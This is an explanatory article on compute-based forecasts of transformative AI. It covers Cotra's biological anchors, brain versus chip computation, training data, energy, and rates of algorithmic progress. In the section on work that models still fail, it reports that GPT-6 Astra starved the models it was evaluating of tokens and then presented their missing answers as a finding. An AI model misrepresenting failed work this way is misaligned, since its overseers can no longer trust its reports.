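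Cotra's main evidence against both readings is that, if either were correct, researchers should already have had more success. She estimates that a model about a tenth the size of a mouse's brain might be enough to learn new video games as quickly as a person does. With one-hour data points, training it as an ordinary network would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so it isn't surprising that nobody had done it. But a mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's, so if genome size determined how much data was needed, training would have cost less than $3 million. Researchers had tried to train models that learn complex skills quickly, without much success. She gives the anchor a weight of 10%.

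### All of evolution

The largest anchor is the computation in the nervous systems of all animals that have lived since neurons first appeared. Animals separated from other forms of life about 600 million years ago, which Cotra rounds to 1e16 seconds. To get a total, she also needs the average amount of computation that all animals together performed per second.

Nematodes, a group of tiny worms, largely determine her answer. About 1e21 of them are alive at any time. One well-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, so Cotra allows roughly 1e4 FLOP/s for each worm. Together they perform 1e25 FLOP/s. The seven billion people in her calculation, at 1e15 FLOP/s each, come to 7e24, nearly as much. But the human population was far smaller for almost all of history, while tiny animals have probably always been about as numerous as they are now. Cotra therefore takes the nematode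 as the typical ancestor:

1e16 seconds × 1e25 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP

In his 2026 essay, Alexander gives this anchor as 1e45 FLOP, which is 10,000 times too high. He describes the same calculation, including the nematodes, but offers no reason for a different result. He also counts five anchors where Cotra has six.

Cotra regards 1e41 FLOP as a generous estimate of what training would need. Natural populations were as large as their surroundings could support, which was larger than an efficient search would need, and an animal's survival often depended on luck. Existing programs are also much more capable than they would be if training were only as efficient as evolution. AlphaStar was trained with 1e23 FLOP, equal to about a hundredth of a second of evolution at 1e25 FLOP/s, yet it could do far more than the first animals with neurons. Cotra still keeps the median at 1e41, partly to allow for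 computation she left out, such as that inside the cells of early animals.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt check the figure against the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. An earlier calculation converted this energy into FLOP at the rate set by Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Ahuja and Schmidt consider that rate far too efficient for living things. Converting at the efficiency of the human brain gives at most 6e40 FLOP, and using the efficiency of the whole body gives at most 2e40. These results are four to six orders of magnitude below the earlier one. If these upper bounds are right, Cotra's median is too high by a factor of at least 1.7 or 5, depending on the bound, which is a small correction to an estimate this rough. The bounds also depend on an estimate of the brain's speed,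 so they would rise tenfold if the brain were ten times faster than assumed.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, raised an objection that could matter much more. Cotra counts only the computation in nervous systems, but rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' environment. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate how much computation this would take but made little progress, because it depends on how detailed the environment has to be. Using as much computation for the environment as for the neurons would only double the total, and would allow about 2e10 FLOP/s for every square metre of the Earth's surface. But if each nematode needed 1e11 FLOP/s for its immediate surroundings, the total would rise to 1e48 FLOP.

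Cotra thinks the model would probably still account for most of the compute. For programs that play video games, running the game and running the program take roughly similar amounts of compute, but she expects larger models could play the same games better. A very large increase would make evolution less useful as an upper limit on what training could require. It would barely change the middle of her overall distribution, because the evolution anchor has only 10% of the weight and already lies far above most of the others.

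### Putting the anchors together

Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the exercise. She takes the long-horizon network as a cautious default and gives an 80% probability that it, or one that needs less compute, would be enough. The three anchors with the lowest medians (lifetime, short horizon and genome) together get 35% of the weight, and adding the medium horizon brings the total to 65%. The median of the combined distribution is therefore near the medium-horizon median of 3e34 FLOP, although the distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

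Cotra found that the middle of the distribution moved little when she gave all the anchors equal weight, or when she used only the three neural-network anchors with equal weights. Alexander reports a similar result when the only anchor is a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. The middle is stable partly because of the anchors Cotra chose. Some require less compute than the medium-horizon anchor and others require more, so they roughly cancel out.

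The low end depends much more on the weights. Dividing the 90% equally among the six anchors would triple the weight of the lifetime anchor, from 5% to 15%. Cotra acknowledged that equal weights give quite different probabilities for the first five or ten years of her forecast. Her employer, Open Philanthropy, cared more about the early years than the later ones, and mainly wanted to know whether transformative AI was plausible within 10 to 20 years.

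## How do today's systems compare with a brain?

At Carlsmith's central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s, one data-centre chip performs about as many operations per second as a brain. The largest known training run took as many operations as 500 such brains would perform in 32 years. His main range runs from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, so both comparisons could change by a factor of 100 in either direction.

### Chips, data centres and running models

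An H100 peaks at 9.89e14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or roughly 1e15. Colossus 2, the largest known data centre at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, therefore peaks near 1.5e21 FLOP/s. Running a model takes far less compute. A model with 1e11 active parameters needs about 2e11 FLOP per token, so writing 50 tokens a second takes about 1e13 FLOP/s.

| System | FLOP/s | Equivalent brains at 1e13 | At 1e15 | At 1e17 |
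|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writing 50 tokens a second | 1e13 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| One H100, at peak | 1e15 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Colossus 2, at peak | 1.5e21 | 150 million | 1.5 million | 15,000 |

The table covers only arithmetic, and the comparison is very different for memory. At one byte per synapse, storing one brain's synapses would take 1,250 to 12,500 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If Colossus 2 has 80 gigabytes per H100-equivalent, it could store only 120 to 1,200 brains, although it has enough arithmetic for 1.5 million at 1e15 FLOP/s per brain.

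Peak FLOP/s is an imperfect guide even to how well chips run today's models. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that capacity for running AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown only 2.6-fold. The measure for agents accounts for memory and communication between chips.

The running model uses 1e13 FLOP/s, which is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, but that would show that 1e13 is enough to match a brain only if the model could do everything a brain can. The figure also depends on how fast the model writes. The same model would use about 7e11 FLOP/s if it wrote at the speed people talk, which is about 2.5 words, or a little over three tokens, a second.

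Developers can also run many copies at once. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system. Anthropic has not published the model's size, but if each of 1,000 subagents used 1e13 FLOP/s throughout, the project took 7e21 FLOP, which a brain at 1e15 FLOP/s would perform in 80 days.

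### Lifetimes in a training run

To compare totals, the table uses Cotra's figure of 32 years (1e9 seconds) for one lifetime and Epoch AI's estimate of 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4, the largest known training run. The last column assumes that Colossus 2 runs at 40% of its peak.

| Brain's speed, FLOP/s | One lifetime, FLOP | Lifetimes in 5e26 FLOP | Time for Colossus 2 to perform one lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
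| 1e13 | 1e22 | 50,000 | 17 seconds |
| 1e15 | 1e24 | 500 | 28 minutes |
| 1e17 | 1e26 | 5 | 46 hours |
| 1e21 | 1e30 | 0.0005 | 53 years |

The estimate of Grok 4's training compute could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, the training run would equal 50 to 5,000 lifetimes of brain computation, and at 1e17 FLOP/s it would equal 0.5 to 50. Counting a lifetime as 18 years instead of 32 would raise every figure in the third column by about 80%.

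Google's PaLM, a language model from April 2022, seems to have been the first to clearly pass 1e24 FLOP. It had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, which gives 2.5e24 by the 6ND formula. Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021, had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens, which gives 8.6e23, or 1.1e24 if one counts a repeated forward pass.

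PaLM could explain jokes and write short programs, but it could not do most people's jobs. So a lifetime of computation at 1e15 FLOP/s was not enough to train a system that could do them with Google's 2022 methods and data. This rules out only the simplest version of the lifetime anchor, since Cotra's median for that anchor is 1e28 FLOP, twenty times the estimate for Grok 4's training.

We also can't tell from PaLM's failure to match a person whether its training method was inefficient or the brain performs more than 1e15 FLOP/s. If the brain performs 1e17 FLOP/s, PaLM was trained with only a fortieth of the compute a brain uses in a lifetime, and the first known model to exceed a full lifetime was Grok 3, in February 2025. If the brain performs 1e13 FLOP/s, T5-11B had exceeded a lifetime by 2019.

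### Results at expert level

Developers have not disclosed the training compute of the best models of late 2026. It is very probably far above 1e24 FLOP, since even GPT-5 took an estimated 5e25.

Some of these models' results match or exceed those of experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and says the model has helped solve long-standing open problems. The blogger Zvi writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Hindustan Times reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer safeguards, accurately predicted the structure of 28 of the 34 capsids it attempted. Capsids are protein shells that can carry gene therapies into the body.

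These claims come mostly from the developers, and test conditions can greatly affect scores. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026) confirms that score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, for a test run with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. With the foundation's standard software, Astra scored 62.7%.

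Outside testers have also seen fast progress. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models struggled to beat the strategy video game Slay the Spire in spring 2026 but won over 90% of runs at its base difficulty six months later.

### Work that models still fail

Epoch AI tests whether models can do the work of its own staff. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. It graded the results by hand against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. It counts a task as ready for automation only if a model meets every requirement.

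The failures often came from poor judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, while a designer given the same task drew a simple one.

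Epoch AI ran the test again in November with six models, including the two that ranked highest on its capabilities index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six met the standard for employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

A score of 65% may overstate how close models are to replacing the staff, because they may have met the easier requirements first. The test can also understate progress. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that models master, scores could stay low while models take over more of the work. Eleven tasks at one research institute are also a small sample.

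Broader tests support the overall result, however:

- The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, from architecture to video editing, and counts a success only when human judges find the work at least as good as a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% at the test's release to 15.8% with Fable 5.
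- GDPx covers 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* gives the best score at its release on 2 November as 12%, with nearly every model at zero in law and finance. By late November GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead, according to Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.
- InnovationEval gives models thousands of dollars' worth of chip time to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they have not seen. In Owen and Bye (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human researchers' improvement.

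Ramez Naam, a writer who is sceptical of short AI timelines, similarly argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in real research than in benchmarks.

A single score for "human level" would hide this unevenness. Noam Brown of OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, agrees that it solves extremely hard problems but finds it bad at working out what the user wanted. Models trained with many human lifetimes of compute, counting the brain at 1e15 FLOP/s, are superhuman at some tasks but can't do an employee's job dependably. Their weaknesses could come from too little compute, but could equally come from how they learn or what they learn from.

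### Words heard and tokens read

The podcast host Dwarkesh, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. He puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the gap close to a millionfold. Published figures give a smaller gap. Llama 3.1 405B trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, about 78,000 times the person's 200 million words. The largest dataset in the European Commission's examples has 36 trillion tokens, 180,000 times the person's total.

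Frontier models use some of the extra data to learn about more subjects than any person's 200 million words could cover, including law, medicine and programming in many languages. But people also learn individual skills from less data. Dwarkesh points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars, even if the teenager's previous 16 years count as training.

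Dwarkesh disputes the reply that evolution did most of the training before birth, arguing that the genome is too small to store what a model learns. He guesses that current frontier models have 5 trillion parameters. At one byte each, these take up about 5,000 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the size of the genome. He thinks it more likely that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, and that people acquire the knowledge itself during their lives.

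But the size of the genome doesn't show how much evolution reduced the data a person needs. A very good learning rule might fit in a few megabytes and still cut that amount a thousandfold. Evolution would then explain much of the gap, but researchers might close it by finding a similar rule.

Including sensory input makes the comparison much less certain. Dwarkesh estimates that everything a person sees, hears and feels by adulthood amounts to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the total is 100 billion, Llama's training data was only about 160 times as large. Counting raw bytes instead of tokens can reverse the result. The two eyes together have about two million ganglion cells, and if each sends one byte per second for 16 hours a day, they send about 8e14 bytes in 18 years. At about four bytes per token, Llama's training text comes to 6e13 bytes.

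Most of the bytes from the eyes repeat what neighbouring cells are sending or what the same cell sent a moment earlier, so the raw count probably exaggerates their value. Dwarkesh also notes that blind people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, which is good evidence that a person doesn't need visual data to become intelligent. His parallel argument about deaf people is weaker, because sign languages are full languages and a child can take one in all day, whereas he claims that people who use only signing and reading take in far less language than others.

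People also learn by choosing what to try next and seeing what happens. Such experience may teach more per word than text that someone else wrote. Models now practise too, through reinforcement learning, but they seem to need far more practice than people do. Dwarkesh contrasts a student, who might do a textbook problem once or twice, with a model, which attempts each problem hundreds or thousands of times. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests this kind of learning with a complex board game. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that each model plays eight games to learn and then two for a score, and that the results suggest AI struggles to learn from experience.

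However, a model with broad training may need much less data to learn a new skill than a system that starts from nothing. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, and beat most systems built specifically for robots. Anthropic says the model's skill with robots extends to tasks it was never explicitly trained to do.

### Would a larger model need less data?

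Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain has 20 to 200 times as many synapses as Dwarkesh's 5 trillion parameters. He argues that size can close only a small part of the gap. The calculation uses a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to their training runs in 2022:

prediction error = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When a developer splits compute optimally between parameters and data, the parameter term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large without raising the total error. That reduces the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Even with infinitely many parameters, Llama would have needed 9,000 times as many tokens as a person encounters words.

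The formula describes one family of models and one way of training them, so it does not limit what a different learning method could achieve. A brain may also do much more computation per word than Llama did in training. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 6e23 FLOP in 18 years, or 3e15 for each of the 200 million words. Llama's training used 2.4e12 FLOP per token, about a thousandth as much. Much of the brain's computation is for seeing and moving, but if even a tenth is for language, a person does about a hundred times as much computation per word as Llama did.

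### Energy

A brain running at 20 watts uses 5,600 kilowatt-hours in 32 years. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly 1,400 watts with the rest of the server and the cooling. At that rate, the 246 million H100-hours that Epoch AI estimates for training Grok 4 would take about 340 million kilowatt-hours, as much energy as 62,000 brains use in 32 years.

Whether the brain is more efficient per operation depends on how many operations it performs per second. At 1e15 FLOP/s, Grok 4's training took only as many operations as a brain performs in 500 lifetimes, so the brain gets about 120 times as many operations from each joule as the chips do. At 1e17 it gets about 12,000 times as many, while at 1e13 the two are nearly equal.

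Running a trained model can take less energy per word than a brain uses. Suppose an H100 runs a model with 1e11 active parameters at 10% of the chip's peak speed. It would generate about 500 tokens a second while drawing 1,400 watts, or roughly 4 joules per word. The brain of a person speaking at 2.5 words a second uses 8 joules per word. A model that generates ten hidden reasoning tokens for each visible one would need about 40 joules per visible word, close to what the speaker's whole body uses at 100 watts.

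The energy spent on training is also shared across every copy of a model, whereas each person has to learn separately. If Grok 4 wrote 1e15 tokens before xAI retired it, its training would add only about 1.2 joules per token.

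## How much do better algorithms add to each operation?

A training run in 2026 gets more out of each FLOP than a run of the same size did in 2020, because developers have found network designs that learn faster, better ways of adjusting the parameters and better training data. Researchers usually call all of this algorithmic progress, and measure it by how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls each year. Estimates of that reduction range from less than twofold to about 60-fold a year.

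### Effective compute

Effective compute combines larger runs and better algorithms in one number:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a base year

Suppose a certain test score took 9e24 FLOP to reach in 2024 and takes 1e24 FLOP in 2026. Algorithms have then become 9 times as efficient in two years, or 3 times as efficient each year. A run of 1e26 FLOP in 2026 has an effective compute of 9e26 FLOP, because a developer using 2024 algorithms would have needed that much to get the same result. If the largest runs also grow fivefold a year, their effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

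This example assumes that a gain measured at 1e24 FLOP also holds at 1e26. Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho questions that assumption in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and much of the disagreement about algorithmic progress is about whether it is correct.

Researchers estimate the gain from each model's training compute, release date and performance. They can pick one score, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a trend line to them. Or they can fit an equation that relates performance to compute and date across many models. A trend line for one score is often based on only a handful of models, and Epoch AI notes that some have given absurd results, such as 30,000-fold progress a year. An equation uses more of the data but can mislead if it has the wrong form.

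### From image recognition to language models

Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much training compute was needed to match the performance of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, it took 44 times less compute than in 2012, so efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Cotra drew on this result in her forecast but assumed slower progress. The study covers only one task, and by 2019 AlexNet's accuracy was far below that of the best classifiers.

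Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted an equation to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a gain of 2.8 times a year. Most people round this to 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year.

Their equation assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false. If the developers with the best algorithms also train the largest models, the equation can't separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of size. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than estimated, or about 12% a year if the rate is divided on a logarithmic scale.

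### Which innovations account for the gains?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual innovations instead of fitting a trend to published models. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

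All the changes together, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better datasets and better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) brings the total to 76. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study estimated the total gain at 22,000, almost 300 times as large.

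Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap by scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They then extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical run for notable models in 2023:

| Innovation | Gain at 1.3e22 FLOP |
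|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early transformers | 352 |
| Increasing parameters and training tokens in equal proportion | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The middle row comes from correcting 2020 advice that put too much of any extra compute into parameters and too little into data. The total works out to 2.1 times a year over eleven years. A total of 22,000 over the same period works out to 2.5 times a year, so the two results are closer as yearly rates than as totals.

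The table extrapolates over five orders of magnitude of compute from the LSTM runs, which used less than 1e17 FLOP. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slope between the two designs by 25% either way, the first two rows still accounted for most of the gain, but the exact totals could change considerably. The largest runs could also have gained more than the table shows, since GPT-4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as the run the table describes.

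### Six times a year, or sixty?

Benchmarks rarely last long enough to compare models across many years, because new models soon reach the top score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model on one scale, so that two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. They then split capability into two parts:

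capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained several sizes in each generation with much the same methods and data, so differences within a generation come mainly from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives:

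yearly gain = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate ranges from 1 to 50 times a year, mostly because k is so uncertain. The first two Llama generations give gains of 5 and 4 times a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they followed the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models, the estimate rose to 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

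The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. The institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and a capability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each level of the index, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median line gives a 16-fold gain per year. A weighted average gives about 60-fold, but the author chose the weights subjectively. He forecast a 20-fold gain for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

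Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the benchmark study, agreed that 3× a year is too low an estimate for this kind of progress.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference arises because MIRI measured how quickly developers can catch up with an existing capability. Catching up is easier than reaching a capability for the first time, partly because a developer can train on the output of a stronger model. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of the performance of BERT, an earlier language model, with 3% of the training compute, but developers had to train BERT first. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models for this reason. A forecast of when the first transformative model will appear should therefore use the rate of progress at the frontier. The catch-up rate is a better guide to how soon other developers could afford to train a similar model.

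The studies also cover different stages of training. The 2024 estimate of 3 times a year is for pre-training, whereas MIRI includes the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. Epoch AI attributes a roughly tenfold saving in pre-training compute to reasoning methods, and that saving falls within the two years that MIRI studied. Developers may also have tuned recent models to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is in real use.

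Better data may matter more than better algorithms. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reported an experiment that combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. At 1e19 FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both cut it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. The two savings overlap a good deal, since together they would have cut compute 44-fold if they were independent.

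The podcast's result probably exaggerates the importance of data for the largest models. Small models can't absorb much, so choosing their text carefully matters more, and some improvements to model design only help at larger scales. The experiment also tested only public recipes, on fairly easy questions. Still, it supports Beren Millidge's argument in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for everything that compute doesn't explain.

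| Study | What it tracks | Gain per year | Range | Value of one 2020 FLOP's work in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Matching AlexNet | 1.7 | | 1/24 FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training of language models | 3 | 2–6 | 1/730 FLOP |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, extrapolated | 2.1 | | 1/86 FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | The most capable models | 6 | 1–50 | 1/47,000 FLOP |
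| MIRI | Catching up | 16–60 | | 1/17 million FLOP or less |

The last column shows how much compute would be needed in 2026 to do the work of one FLOP in 2020 if each rate had held for six years. The catch-up rate can't have held that long. Even at 16 times a year, a developer could now match GPT-3 with about 2e16 FLOP, which one H100 performs in under 20 seconds at its peak. At 6 times a year, the same chip would need less than two hours, which also seems far too little. The higher rates may describe a recent burst of progress, or only some levels of capability.

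Ho's own best guess, counting post-training, is that algorithms improve by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He admits that the evidence is poor. As a check, he compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model from 2025 that took about the same compute to train. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the difference implies progress by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

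### Can algorithms be separated from compute?

Growth in compute and progress in algorithms probably aren't independent, although multiplying their growth rates treats them as if they were. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute. Some improvements also look unimpressive in small experiments, so a developer without enough compute might never discover them.

Larger training runs can also make algorithms appear to improve when nobody has invented anything. Gundlach and colleagues describe a developer that trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM increases with scale, and so grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. The measured rate of progress is therefore 63% a year or zero, depending on which older design the researcher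 uses as the baseline.

Other innovations make large runs possible without saving any FLOP. Dwarkesh Podcast mentions changes that keep training stable as models grow. A study of compute efficiency would measure little or no gain from them, even though a run of 1e26 FLOP might fail without them.

If algorithmic gains depend on scale, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. If growth in compute then fell to 2.5-fold, a forecaster who treated the two as independent would expect effective compute to grow 7.5-fold. But if algorithmic progress slowed to twofold as a result, effective compute would grow only fivefold.

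Recent experience suggests, however, that capability doesn't closely track training compute. Epoch AI says models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the likelier explanation. Using models to write or filter data also takes compute, but most estimates of training compute leave that out.

### OpenAI's prediction error

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released a measure of progress that doesn't rely on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which are models that have only been through pre-training:

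log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

A lower score means better predictions. The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99, which means it typically gives the correct token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 scores about 0.91, or 40%. A later model, at about 0.76, or 47%, began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. He expects more new capabilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

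According to Zvi, OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The score began to fall with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

The flat period is hard to reconcile with pre-training algorithms that improve threefold a year, which would have made them about 20 times as efficient. Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-5's pre-training used between 0.8 and 2.1 times GPT-4's total training compute. If GPT-5.2 was similar, OpenAI got about the same prediction error from about the same compute. But OpenAI may have used better algorithms to make its models smaller and cheaper to run. A smaller model needs more training compute to reach the same error, so the improvement would not be visible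 from the score alone.

Changing the tokenizer could also hide progress. OpenAI switched to a larger set of tokens with GPT-4o, and Zvi reports concern that the chart may not correct for this. A larger set usually means longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If tokens became 10% longer, a model that predicted the text as well as GPT-4 would score 1.00 instead of 0.91. Dividing the total error by the number of characters or bytes in the text removes this effect, as *The weighted perplexity benchmark* explains. The switch can't explain the fall since GPT-5.3, though, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

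There is little held-out text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Zvi doubts this. The choice of code as the test also matters, because a developer could lower its score by training on more code without improving much at anything else. OpenAI says that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

Models from different companies are even harder to compare, because they use different tokenizers and training data. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model only because OpenAI gave it access to the test text and the two companies use the same tokenizer. Reasoning also makes models far more capable without lowering their log-perplexity, so this measure misses those gains.

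OpenAI attributes most of the steep improvement in 2026 to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to AI systems that helped with the work. It doesn't say how much compute each model used, so outsiders can't work out how much of the improvement came from better algorithms.

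## How far do forecast dates move when the estimates change?

A compute forecast depends on how far the largest training run is from the compute required, and on how fast effective compute grows. At the growth rates discussed below, raising the estimate of the brain's speed from the bottom of Carlsmith's range to the top delays the forecast date by 7 to 13 years. Tripling the yearly growth factor can bring the date forward by ten years.

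### The basic calculation

If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, then:

years remaining = log(requirement ÷ present effective compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

In base ten, the first logarithm is the number of orders of magnitude still to cover, and the second is the number covered each year. GPT-3 took about 3e23 FLOP to train in 2020, so a requirement of 3e35 FLOP was twelve orders of magnitude away. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it gains 0.556 orders of magnitude a year and covers that distance in 22 years. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it gains 1.03 orders of magnitude a year and needs 12 years. Both growth factors come from Scott Alexander's 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten, where he says forecasters expected the lower one but growth matched the higher one.

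For a given growth rate, an error in the estimated compute requirement shifts the forecast date by a fixed number of years. If the estimate is ten times too low, the true date is 1.8 years later than forecast at the slower growth rate and about one year later at the faster one. An error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens the whole wait proportionally, so it changes the date most when the requirement is far away.

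### A faster brain, and slower growth after 2030

Under Cotra's neural-network anchors, the training compute required grows as the 1.8 power of the brain's speed, so Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude for that speed becomes a range of 7.2 orders of magnitude for training compute. The table uses a gap of twelve orders of magnitude at a brain speed of 1e15 FLOP/s and counts from mid-2020.

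| Brain's speed, FLOP/s | Gap in 2020, orders of magnitude | Growth of 3.6 a year | Growth of 10.7 a year | 10.7 until mid-2030, then 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 8.4 | 2035 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 1e15 | 12 | 2042 | 2032 | 2034 |
| 1e17 | 15.6 | 2048 | 2035 | 2043 |

The range of estimates for the brain's speed moves the forecast date by 13 years at the slower rate and 7 at the faster. Under the lifetime and genome anchors, which rise only in proportion to the brain's speed, the same range moves the date by about 7 years at the slower rate and about 4 at the faster.

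The last column allows for a slowdown. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, expected growth in compute to start slowing in about four years, and limits on money, power and chips point to a similar date. Growth by a factor of 2.5 a year is roughly what would remain if spending on training stopped rising while chip performance per dollar kept improving by a factor of 1.49 a year and algorithms by 1.7.

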